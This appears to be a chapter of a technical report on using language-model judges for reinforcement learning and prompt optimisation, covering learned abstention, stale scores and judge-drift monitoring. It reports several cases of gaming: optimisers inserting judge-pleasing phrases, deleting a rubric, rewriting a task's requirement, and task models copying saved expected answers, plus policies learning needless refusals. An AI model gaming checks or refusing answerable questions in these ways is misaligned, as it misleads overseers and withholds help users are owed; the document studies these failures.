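Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this case in 814 training runs. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". Each run trained the policy using GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, then tested it on about 750 others. The main judges were models of similar size that gave a probability that an answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer.

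An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. If an answer has probability c of being right and the judge makes no mistakes, answering earns c on average. Answering therefore pays only if c is above 0.5. With a faulty judge, answering earns c(1 − FNR) + (1 − c)·FPR, which exceeds 0.5 when

c > (0.5 − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

The table shows the results of this formula for one of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, grading the Llama policy on PopQA. PopQA contains factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, but Yue and Vance used only those about the most popular subjects for training and the main tests. They varied the judge's strictness by changing the probability an answer needed to pass.

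| Answers the judge accepts | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence at which answering pays | "I don't know" on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (default) | 13% | 49% | 3% | 1% |
| 64% (as many as the answer key) | 26% | 18% | 57% | 26% |
| 49% | 42% | 6% | 85% | 48% |
| 37% | 56% | 2% | never | 61% |

With the default judge, even a wild guess is worth making, and the policy learned to answer nearly every question. The strictest judge rejects so many right answers that answering loses reward on average even if the policy is always right, so answering is worthwhile only on questions where that judge accepts answers more often than usual.

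Most of the false rejections at the strictest setting were unavoidable. Before training, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts only 37% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the right ones. This judge rejected 56% of them, and the harm came from which ones it rejected.

### Twelve answers among 750

Seventeen of the PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and the strictest Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but an answer needed about 0.98 to pass.

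Yue and Vance then tested the trained policies on 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama had given the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 and 1% of the present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases, it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. Training had changed whether Llama answered, but left most of its ability to give the right capital intact.

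To test whether the 12 verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. They did two runs for each policy and setting.

| Former-state answers rejected, of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
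| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test on Llama with a more lenient list, based on the Qwen judge when it accepted as many answers as the key. The policy refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the list accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when the list rejected them. All three runs with rejections lost far more than any of the three runs without.

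Real judges at this lenient setting gave more variable results. Llama refused 42% of the capitals with the Qwen judge, but individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. With judges from the Gemma and OLMo families, it refused only 3% and 7%.

### Why some verdicts spread to new questions

Rewarding a wrong answer had little effect on the policy's answers to other questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. Yue and Vance also built a reward that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function, which gives arbitrary but repeatable results. After training, it accepted at least 83% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorised individual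 rewarded answers.

A policy can, by contrast, detect a question's type from the question itself. When Yue and Vance rejected most right answers to certain types of question, the effect on new questions was 87% as large as on training questions. When they did the same to a random half of the questions of every type, almost none of the effect carried over to new questions. Rewarded forms of answer also carried over. For example, a bonus for long wrong answers made policies write longer answers to new questions. How far these effects spread depended on whether the policy could detect a pattern. A direct test found no clear difference in how far false rejections and false acceptances spread.

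Correct verdicts on single answers did not generalise to other answers either. Yue and Vance compared trained policies with a simple rule for the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where they agree least, matching the trained policy's overall abstention rate. Policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.3 points above it. Across the answer keys and the judges that could identify correct answers, this information corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

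### Why the policy became more extreme than its judge

Judges were harsher on former states than on present-day ones, but only by degree. Even when Llama named the right capital, the strictest OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of its answers for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones.

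The reward partly explains this. Abstaining earns 0.5. If a policy can tell former states from present-day ones but cannot tell which answers the judge will accept, answering about former states earns it 0.16 on average, so it does best to refuse all of those questions. Answering about present-day states earns slightly more than abstaining, 0.54, so it does best to answer all of those. In line with this, Llama refused most of the former-state capitals its own judge would have accepted.

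This account does not predict the exact refusal rates. Rejecting 4 of the 12 training answers leaves an average reward of 0.67, yet Llama then refused 85% of the questions about capitals. The many other rejections in that experiment had probably already pushed it towards abstaining, since it refused 31% even when the judge accepted all 12. Yue and Vance also found that a rule based on expected reward alone did not explain the differences between judges.

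### Losses that averages hide

The 12 questions with former-state answers make up 1.6% of the training questions. If a policy abstained on the same share of new questions, all of which it could have answered correctly, its abstention rate would rise by 1.6 points. Its true reward would fall by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, because abstaining earns half as much as a correct answer. In the lenient experiment, runs with identical verdicts differed by up to 3.4 points, so a loss of this size would be hard to notice.

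A policy that refuses more often in one category can also refuse less often in others. Across all the datasets, policies trained with the strictest judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall abstention rate. The strict judges therefore changed which known answers the policies withheld but had little effect on how many.

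A team relying on standard measurements would reasonably choose a harmful setting. When the Qwen judge's threshold was set so that it accepted as many answers as the key, Llama's true reward was 81, compared with 82 at the default threshold, and Llama gave only a third as many wrong answers. But at this setting, Llama refused to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states.

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems when majority votes serve as labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

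Yue and Vance recommend looking for lost categories before training. The team has the judge score answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, then counts the rejections by type of question. This needs no labels, since about nine in ten such answers are right. After training, the team counts refusals by type of question and compares them with what the model answered before training.

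The count before training helped them find a second loss, on questions of the form "In what country is X?". They tested for it on fresh PopQA questions, which included obscure subjects. Llama policies trained with the strictest judges refused 83% of the fresh questions of this type that the untrained model had reliably got right. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. At the more lenient setting, the judges caused no measurable extra loss of this kind, and the count no longer predicted which question types the policies would refuse.

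The check also depends on how a team defines its categories. Among ten types of question, those about capitals had the lowest rejection rate before training, at 18%, because most were about familiar countries. A check on all the capital questions together would have missed the problem with former states.

### Alternatives to a stricter judge

A panel of five judges did not prevent the loss. Yue and Vance set the panel to accept an answer if at least three judges did, and made it as strict overall as the strictest single judges. Because the judges made many of the same errors, the panel rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. A looser panel would have rejected only 2 to 4 of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

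Another option is to keep the judge lenient and increase the reward for abstaining. When "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.85, policies trained with default judges lost no more former-state capitals than policies trained on the answer key at the same abstention rate. But the judge kept rewarding wrong answers, and the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen judge gave twice as many of them as the one trained on the answer key.

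A reward based on the policy's own answers from before training worked better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, the majority answer was treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method needed no labels or judge.

Across six combinations of policy and dataset, with three runs each, policies trained this way scored 0.2 points below those trained on the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). They refused to give about 10% of the former-state capitals they had known. A judge with access to the reference answers still did 3.1 points better than the vote.

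The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. On one combination, it scored 3.4 points below the answer key, because answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. Requiring 27 samples to agree fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes a set of labelled examples. Requiring all 32 to agree made Llama refuse 59% of the questions about former-state capitals.

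These results also come from short runs with a vote fixed in advance. Gupta and Joshi review longer runs that used the policy's current majority answer as the label. In one, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

### Beyond short factual questions

The effect also occurred on a third dataset, NQ-open, where the judge was an answer key rather than a language model. The key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because they did not match its short reference strings. The rejected answers came from all kinds of question, and the policies learned to abstain in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs refused everything. With refusals blocked, those four runs got 4% of questions right, compared with 26% before training.

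Smaller models showed the same spread of rejections, but more weakly. All the main runs used a strong KL penalty. Without it, policies changed many more of their answers, so the finding that knowledge survives may not hold for other training recipes. Nobody has replicated the results. Both lost categories involve simple questions with an obvious common form.

Yue and Vance also tried to extend the work to open-ended requests. They had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and had two judges score the responses. For example, a judge that rejected helpful answers to harmless medical questions might teach a policy to refuse medical questions. But the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so Yue and Vance trained no policy on this task. It is still unknown whether a strict judge can make a policy stop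 answering a whole kind of open-ended request.

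## When an automatic prompt optimiser trusts the judge

Changing a model's prompt, without changing its weights, can also shift its outputs towards what a judge wrongly rewards. A prompt optimiser is a program that rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. If an automated judge supplies the score, the optimiser tends to find instructions that raise the score, whether or not they improve the model's work.

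### The loop and how it differs from training

In each round, a language model reads the current prompt and some of its failures, then proposes an edit. The task model, which does the actual work, runs with the edited prompt on a set of test cases, and a judge scores the outputs. The program keeps the edit if the score is high enough and otherwise restores the earlier prompt. Published optimisers such as GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad differ mainly in how they propose edits and choose among candidates.

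Running and scoring the cases takes nearly all the computation. In a run on 100 cases described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), proposing and reviewing the edits took about 15,000 tokens and running the evaluation took about 45 million. The computation needed is one reason to keep test sets small, and Wahi's ten sets had between 9 and 100 cases.

Luck matters more when the test set is small. Suppose ten edited prompts would each pass on 70% of all possible inputs, and their failures are independent. On 20 test cases, the best of the ten would pass about 17 on average, or 85%. This is another example of the optimiser's curse, with the pass rate as the score.

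Prompt edits are also discrete, whereas training shifts probabilities in small steps. A second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), contains no new experiments but points out that a cap on the size of an edit limits changes in behaviour less directly than a KL penalty does, because one line can change behaviour greatly while a long addition may change little. A single accepted instruction can therefore put a flaw into nearly every answer, even if the model hardly ever produced it before.

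The main advantage of optimising a prompt over training a model is that people can read the result. They can compare two prompts line by line and undo an edit, which they can't do with weights. But reading an edit does not reveal its effect. In one of Wahi's loops, four cases timed out because the prompt included an instruction to read a file and the model had no file tools. A new instruction to skip the file fixed two of the cases when it was placed below the original instruction, and all four when it was placed above it and worded to take priority.

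### Four sources of false progress

Wahi ran prompt-optimisation loops in production for several months in 2026, on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The report is a single author's account of internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Most figures come from one run each, and all the models belong to one family. The report is therefore more useful for learning what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does. Wahi describes eleven failures and groups them by whether they arose in the judge, the software around it, the labels, or the response to the score.

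The judge was too lenient about serious defects in tidy code. It gave one service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would crash the program under sustained load. A human expert gave the same code 1 out of 5.

The second kind of failure came from the software that reads the judge's output. The optimiser was rewriting the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to the reference scores, and it replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any scores, and the software recorded each missing score as a 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the optimisation loop promoted the prompt with no rubric.

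A constant score of 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because it is near the middle of the scale, even though it doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. If people gave three programs 2, 3 and 4, a generous judge that gave them 4, 4 and 5 would be off by 1.33 on average, while a constant 3 would be off by 0.67.

The third failure began with corrupted labels. When certain text was missing from a record, the software that imported human reviews labelled the contract as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it was not. One mislabelled contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The task model correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as wrong. To raise the score, the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt.

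The last group contains two ways of exploiting the score. In one, the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with set phrases containing terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. In the other, the task models had access to files, found results saved from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract set, compared with 68.1% without file access and saved results.

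### Trying to repair the judge

A team can run the same kind of loop on the judge's prompt, as in *PromptOps* (2026), and may have to repeat it as traffic changes. Wahi ran six rounds on a judge that rated code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5. The table converts the reported exact-match percentages into counts.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches, of 54 | Average error |
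|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a second kind of leak | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the instructions had no measurable effect. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and only made the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so reasons written after the score can justify it but not influence it. The commit-first judging in Zhou's experiments also worked by specifying what the judge had to write before its verdict.

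Round 6 improved on the original prompt by 5.6 percentage points, or three more matches. The 9.3-point gain that Wahi reports compares round 6 with round 5, the worst round. The fall in average error is somewhat better evidence of improvement, since it uses the size of every error. Wahi calls a replication with other model families the most valuable follow-up.

Wahi also acknowledges a weakness in the reference scores. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories. Wahi tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to score the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures agreement between two models.

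This also makes another of Wahi's findings harder to interpret. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human scores on 80% of them, but it matched only 51.9% of the scores in the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. If those 15 were the ones the engineers scored, the prompt matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39. The other 39 were new to the prompt, but their scores also came from a model instead of people, so either difference could explain the drop.

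### Safeguards around the loop

Wahi recommends treating the judge as an adviser and letting fixed rules overrule it. The resulting system, PROCTOR, divides the work among four roles. A critic explains why cases failed but may not propose new text. A writer drafts an edit from the critic's explanation. An auditor, which is also a language model, approves or rejects the draft. Only the coordinator has tools, so it alone can run tests and change the prompt. The task models run without access to saved results.

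Each edit has to pass three gates:

- Mechanical checks reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (five in a major restructuring), tells the model to read files or run commands, or alters the required output format. The auditor cannot overrule a rejection.
- The auditor reads the edit and judges, among other things, whether it states a general rule or memorises particular cases.
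- The coordinator applies the edit, runs the training cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

If a set has at least 20 cases, the coordinator also puts some aside at the start and never shows them to the other roles. It reads only the overall pass rate on these held-out cases. If the training pass rate rises while the held-out rate does not, the system warns of overfitting.

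The final safeguard is a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered the value of such cases by accident, when runs that copied saved answers passed a faulty case that required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation. Wahi now plants them deliberately and investigates any perfect score.

Wahi counts 13 interventions by these safeguards over about 50 rounds. In six of them, the edit passed the mechanical checks and the auditor but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This suggests that edits need to be tested by running them, even after a review with an explicit rubric.

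The count overstates the benefit somewhat. It includes the deleted rubric, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the automatic gate promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. Two other interventions rejected edits for having too many examples. The writer's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the mechanical check allowed one, so those edits may have followed the instructions. Wahi also does not compare PROCTOR with a loop that lacks these safeguards.

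### What the safeguards miss

In Wahi's two contract sets, a language model still decides whether each output passes, so its judgements determine the pass rate used to decide whether to keep an edit. An edit that fills explanations with terms the judge tends to reward could pass the mechanical checks and raise the score on both training and held-out cases. Held-out cases can expose a prompt that has memorised its training cases, but not one that exploits a bias the judge shows on all cases. If the held-out cases come from the same data as the training cases, they also share any systematic labelling errors.

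The held-out sets were also small. All seven compliance sets had fewer than 20 cases, so they had no held-out cases. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence of a real improvement.

The other safeguards have gaps too. The mechanical checks detect only the phrases on their list. An impossible case reveals copying only if the model also copies the answer to that case. The auditor has the usual weaknesses of a judge. It also explains each rejection to the writer, which may try up to three times, so the writer can learn what the auditor accepts, as an optimiser does with any other judge. Wahi lists some failures as unsolved, such as a judge that treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year contract term.

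Some loops do not use the judge to choose the final prompt. In the production process described in *SAGE* (2026), the developers use offline tests for safety and flattery only to exclude candidate prompts. They then try the remaining prompts on real users for about 48 hours and keep the one with the highest next-day retention. Retention is also only a proxy for quality, but a prompt cannot raise it just by using words that a judge scores highly.

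### When mechanical gates reject better prompts

Mechanical gates can also block real improvements. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) set out their hypotheses and tests before running the prompt optimisers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. In one task, HotpotQA, the model had to answer questions by combining facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt also required a particular output format, with no text before or after it. The only feedback the optimisers received was whether the answer matched the key.

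Accuracy on new questions rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. The new prompts still contained the format rule, but they led the model to reason before answering, so between 14% and 47% of responses reached the 200-token limit before giving an answer.

Han and Kim tried two gates. The first rejected any candidate prompt that broke the unscored requirements more often than the starting prompt did. It rejected all 21 candidates, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. The second gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement. This reduced violations but lowered accuracy by 6 points for GEPA and 14 for TextGrad. Under this gate, MIPROv2 never got beyond the starting prompt, which scored close to zero because it broke the strict format rule more than 90% of the time.

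When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, every response finished and accuracy reached 55% to 64%. A gate had rejected prompts that were much better under a higher limit. Whether it should have rejected them depends on the software that receives the answers, since a strict parser would still fail on responses that begin with reasoning.

### Prompts that fit one judge

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimising a prompt with one judge also raises its scores from another. They optimised prompts for Swiss law exam questions with either a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, then had both judges score answers to new questions. The table shows their results in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over four task models.

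| Judge used by the optimiser | Gain with the same judge | Gain with the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (lenient) | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (strict) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Prompts optimised for the strict judge lost about a quarter of their gain when the judge changed. Those optimised for the lenient judge lost nothing on average, though that average depends on one task model that gained 12 points. Elganayni and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' feedback. The strict judge's feedback was about things that answers should not have included, and it led the optimiser to add narrow rules, such as how to treat the tax position of one type of partnership. The lenient judge's feedback was mostly about omissions, and it led to general advice about structure.

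The experiment used only two judges and one random seed, so strictness may not be the cause. All eight transfers between single judges still produced a gain, so the overfitting was partial. But no lawyers scored the answers. Elganayni and colleagues read ten of the most improved answers and found them more detailed and legally plausible. All ten were also longer, so part of the gain could be due to both judges scoring longer answers higher.

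Optimisers can also game the criteria by changing the task. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) optimised requests with precise conditions, such as a minimum number of sentences. One optimiser, TextGrad, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", which makes the check easier to pass but is not what the user asked for. GPT-4.1 flagged this kind of gaming in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from their own method, PrefPO. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

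### Prompts that held up

An optimiser can do well with only a judge's verdicts if the judge can recognise correct answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser that uses no labels. It compares prompts in pairs, with Llama-3.3-70B choosing the better output, and favours the comparisons likely to be most informative. Wu and colleagues then tested the winning prompts on new questions with known answers. On 13 of 16 reasoning tasks, the prompts were more accurate than those from any other label-free method tested. On a task about spotting lies, accuracy was 94%, compared with 86% for the next best method and 77% with no added instructions.

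The results were worse where the judge was weak. When two prompts gave different answers on a task about geometric shapes, the judge chose the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 85% on the task about lies. The geometry prompt selected using the judge was 11.4 points less accurate than the one selected using labels. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the judge, it chose correctly on geometry 87% of the time, and the optimiser found better prompts.

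Wu and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, where Llama-3.3-70B both guided the search and scored the result. Four other judges, given the same outputs and reference answers, also rated the new prompts above those from a rival method. Ten people, who didn't know which method had produced which output, then compared outputs on 20 questions where Llama had scored the two methods differently. On average, 87% of them preferred the output Llama had scored higher. The test is small, but it directly compares the judge's scores with people's preferences on optimised outputs.

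## When scores go stale

A judge score describes one system, working on one set of inputs, as graded by one judge under one standard. If any of these changes, the score may no longer describe what a team is deciding about. It is then a stale score, and nothing in the number itself gives this away. A score can expire in four ways:

- **The judge changed.** A provider updates the model behind the judge, or a colleague edits its prompt, and the same outputs would now get different scores.
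- **The system changed.** A new release or further training produces outputs that nobody has scored.
- **The inputs changed.** Users ask different questions from those in the test set.
- **The standard changed.** People have revised their view of what a good output is.

A change in inputs alone can shift a score substantially. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of billing questions correctly but only 50% of technical ones. If billing questions fall from 80% of traffic to 50%, the true success rate falls from 82% to 70%, even though neither the assistant nor the judge has changed.

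### A better release with a lower score

Changing the judge can make an improved system score lower. Suppose true success rises from 70% to 76% between two releases, and a new judge replaces the old one between them. Both judges accept 90% of good outputs, but the old judge accepts 30% of bad outputs and the new one only 10%. The old release scores 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 72.0%, under the old judge. The new release scores 0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.10, or 70.8%, under the new one.

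| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old release (70% good) | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| New release (76% good) | 75.6% | 70.8% |

The new release is clearly better within either column. But the team's dashboard shows a decline because it compares 72.0% with 70.8%, which come from different columns.

If the team trusts the dashboard and rolls the release back, about 60 more tasks in every 1,000 will fail. The score then drops again, to 66.0%, because the stricter judge is now grading the worse release. The team could realise its mistake at this point, or it could start looking for a second fault that doesn't exist.

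The opposite mistake is to attribute the whole of a drop in score to a change of judge. Suppose the new release is worse, and only 66% of its outputs are good. The score falls from 72.0% to 62.8%, and the team dismisses the drop because it knows the new judge is stricter. But the change of judge explains only 6.0 points of the drop, from 72.0% to 66.0%. The other 3.2 points come from a fall in true success from 70% to 66%. If a lenient judge replaces a strict one, a regression may not show up at all. With the numbers in the table, quality could fall from 76% to 70% while the score rose from 70.8% to 72.0%.

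The simplest way to avoid both mistakes is to have the new judge score the old release's stored outputs, which gives the missing 66.0%. A team that has measured both judges' error rates can also correct the scores.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports a large shift in scores after MagicSchool, an educational AI company, replaced a single judge with a panel and rewrote the criteria. The share of benchmark outputs flagged for over-refusal, meaning needless refusals to help, fell from 10.76% to 0.20%. Both versions caught every case in a separate pool of egregious examples. The company made the switch to reduce false alarms, but a chart of the flag rate that didn't mark the date of the switch would make it look as if over-refusal had almost disappeared.

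### Using fixed items to test the judge

Comparing an old judge with its replacement is easy only if the team knows the judge has changed. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that providers may update or retire models without notice, so earlier findings about a judge need regular checking.

An anchor set is a fixed set of items with fixed human labels, which the current judge re-scores from time to time. Because the items stay the same when the product changes, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels means the judge has changed.

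*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines an anchor set with an ordinary quality monitor, in which a cheap judge scores every output and a stronger judge scores a sample. The monitor raises an alarm if quality on any combination of topic and criterion falls well below its starting level. Because it treats the strong judge as correct, it can raise a false alarm if that judge becomes stricter. A second test therefore tracks the strong judge's scores on the anchors. In the main setup, the strong judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth item.

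A simple rule combines the two tests to identify whether the cause is the judge or the system. If the anchor alarm comes before the monitor's alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the rule attributes the cause to the judge. If the monitor raises an alarm and the anchors raise none throughout the guard window, the rule attributes the cause to the system.

### How the betting test works

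Both tests work like a series of bets at fair odds. Before each re-scoring, a gambler bets that the judge has become stricter. The gambler's stake grows if the judge's score is lower than usual relative to the human label, and shrinks if it is higher. As long as the judge has not changed, gains and losses balance on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting goes on.

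With five criteria and two directions (stricter and more lenient), there are ten such gamblers. Li's test raises an alarm when any of them reaches a stake of 100, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%.

For each re-scoring, let g be the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let b be its average at the start. A gambler who bets an amount λ on a stricter judge multiplies the stake by

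1 + λ(b − g).

Suppose b is 0.5 and the judge's scores drop by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that g becomes 0.4. With λ = 1, every re-scoring adds 10% to the stake, which passes 100 after 49 re-scorings. If one item in five is re-scored, that takes 245 items. Real gaps vary from item to item, which slows the growth. Li's method also adjusts λ as it goes, using only earlier results so that the game stays fair.

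The usual alternative is a z-test, which checks whether the difference between a recent window of scores and the starting level is larger than chance would normally produce. At the 5% level, a single test gives a false alarm one time in 20, but the risk grows when a monitor repeats the test after every new score. With 27 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 75%. Because successive windows overlap, a real monitor needs more tests to reach 75%, but it also runs a great many. The betting test avoids this problem because its guarantee covers all the checks together.

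### What the anchors caught

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets with human ratings, one of assistant answers and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The judge changed after item 300. In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt.

| | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New model: change detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 |
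| Stricter prompt: judge named, guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt: judge named, guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change: false alarms from the anchor test | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms from the rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

Detecting the new model 60 times out of 60 is less impressive than it looks. The test needed a median of about 500 items to detect the change, and with only 50 anchors, re-scored after every twentieth item, it caught 4 of 60. A separate comparison in the same paper puts the detection rate at 97%, perhaps because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The new model was also more lenient on most criteria, and the monitor responds only to falling scores, so there was little risk of wrongly blaming the system being judged.

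The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule, because it pushed scores down and set off the monitor. But half of the 120 runs also contained a real regression in the system. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those too, reasoning that a team cannot trust the monitor until it has re-established the judge's baseline. A team that took that verdict to mean the product was fine would miss a real regression in up to half of the runs.

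Too few anchors can make the problem worse. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, re-scoring 50 anchors after every twentieth item revealed the change too slowly, and the monitor raised its alarm first. The rule then wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on the assistant answers. This never happened with 200 anchors re-scored four times as often. Widening the guard window also helps, and its only drawback is a delay before the rule can attribute a change to the system.

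The main setup costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and people must first label the anchors. A version at 21% of the strong judge's cost misses most regressions in the system. The main setup caught 56 of 60 regressions on the summaries but only 41 of 60 on the assistant answers. All these figures come from a single author's tests on simulated streams with Gemini judges, so performance in a live product is still unknown.

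An anchor set can also miss problems with the judge. Li pools the anchors across topics, which makes a change confined to one topic harder to detect. Because the items are old, they cannot show how the judge handles new kinds of output. A judge can agree with the label on every anchor and still accept the empty or flattering answers that a policy has since learned to write.

### When the cases change

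Agreement with people can also fall when the judge stays the same but the cases change. *PromptOps* calls this judge drift and tests whether repeated tuning of the judge's prompt can repair it. The experiments used streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After turn 214, the mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly. An optimiser could revise the judge's prompt at six scheduled points, including turn 163, the last before the change, and turn 265, the first after it.

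The judge's prompt stayed the same between those two points, and the judge's errors grew. The table shows the average error for GPT-5.4-nano, in rating-scale points, on streams of one type with three of the prompt-tuning methods.

| Tuning method | Before the change | Just after | After the next tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scoring criteria | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
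| General rules, then new criteria | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Revised instructions, then new examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Tuning recovered part of the loss. By the end, all 12 combinations of method and judge model did better than the original prompt, but most had a smaller advantage than before the change.

Performance dropped most for the prompts tuned to the earlier cases. The reported figures imply that the original, untuned prompt did not get worse on these streams. Its error with GPT-5.4-nano fell from roughly 0.8 before the change to 0.6 after it. So the experiment shows more about the risk of fitting a judge closely to recent traffic than about judges in general. *PromptOps* also raises this risk but doesn't claim to have proved it.

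Tuning in response to a rise in recent errors, rather than on a schedule, reduced the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 with one method and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. But the software received the human rating of every turn immediately. A team with such complete feedback would have little need for an automated judge, and real feedback is sparse, late and sometimes wrong. The results come from one dataset, with three repetitions per condition.

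### When systems start using the judge

A new system can make a judge less reliable even if its outputs are better. Dietz and colleagues show this with Umbrela, a language-model judge that rates how relevant a passage is to a search query. On 60 search systems from a 2024 research competition, Umbrela and human assessors disagreed about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs.

Dietz and colleagues then used Umbrela's ratings to reorder each system's results. This generally improved the results according to human assessors, so a developer would have good reason to do it. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its disagreement with the human assessors rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under Umbrela's ratings, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human ratings.

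Umbrela's good record came from systems that mostly did not use it. Once systems did use it, that record no longer held, even though Umbrela, the queries and the standard were unchanged. Researchers therefore need to report which systems they used to validate a judge. Dietz and colleagues point out that researchers typically validate judges on older systems, although judges are meant to recognise the best new ones.

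### Reward models that fall behind the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step. A reward model trained on comparisons of the starting policy's answers becomes outdated as the policy's new answers grow less like them. The standard remedy in early work was to train in rounds. People compared answers from the current policy, developers retrained the reward model on those comparisons, and the policy's training continued.

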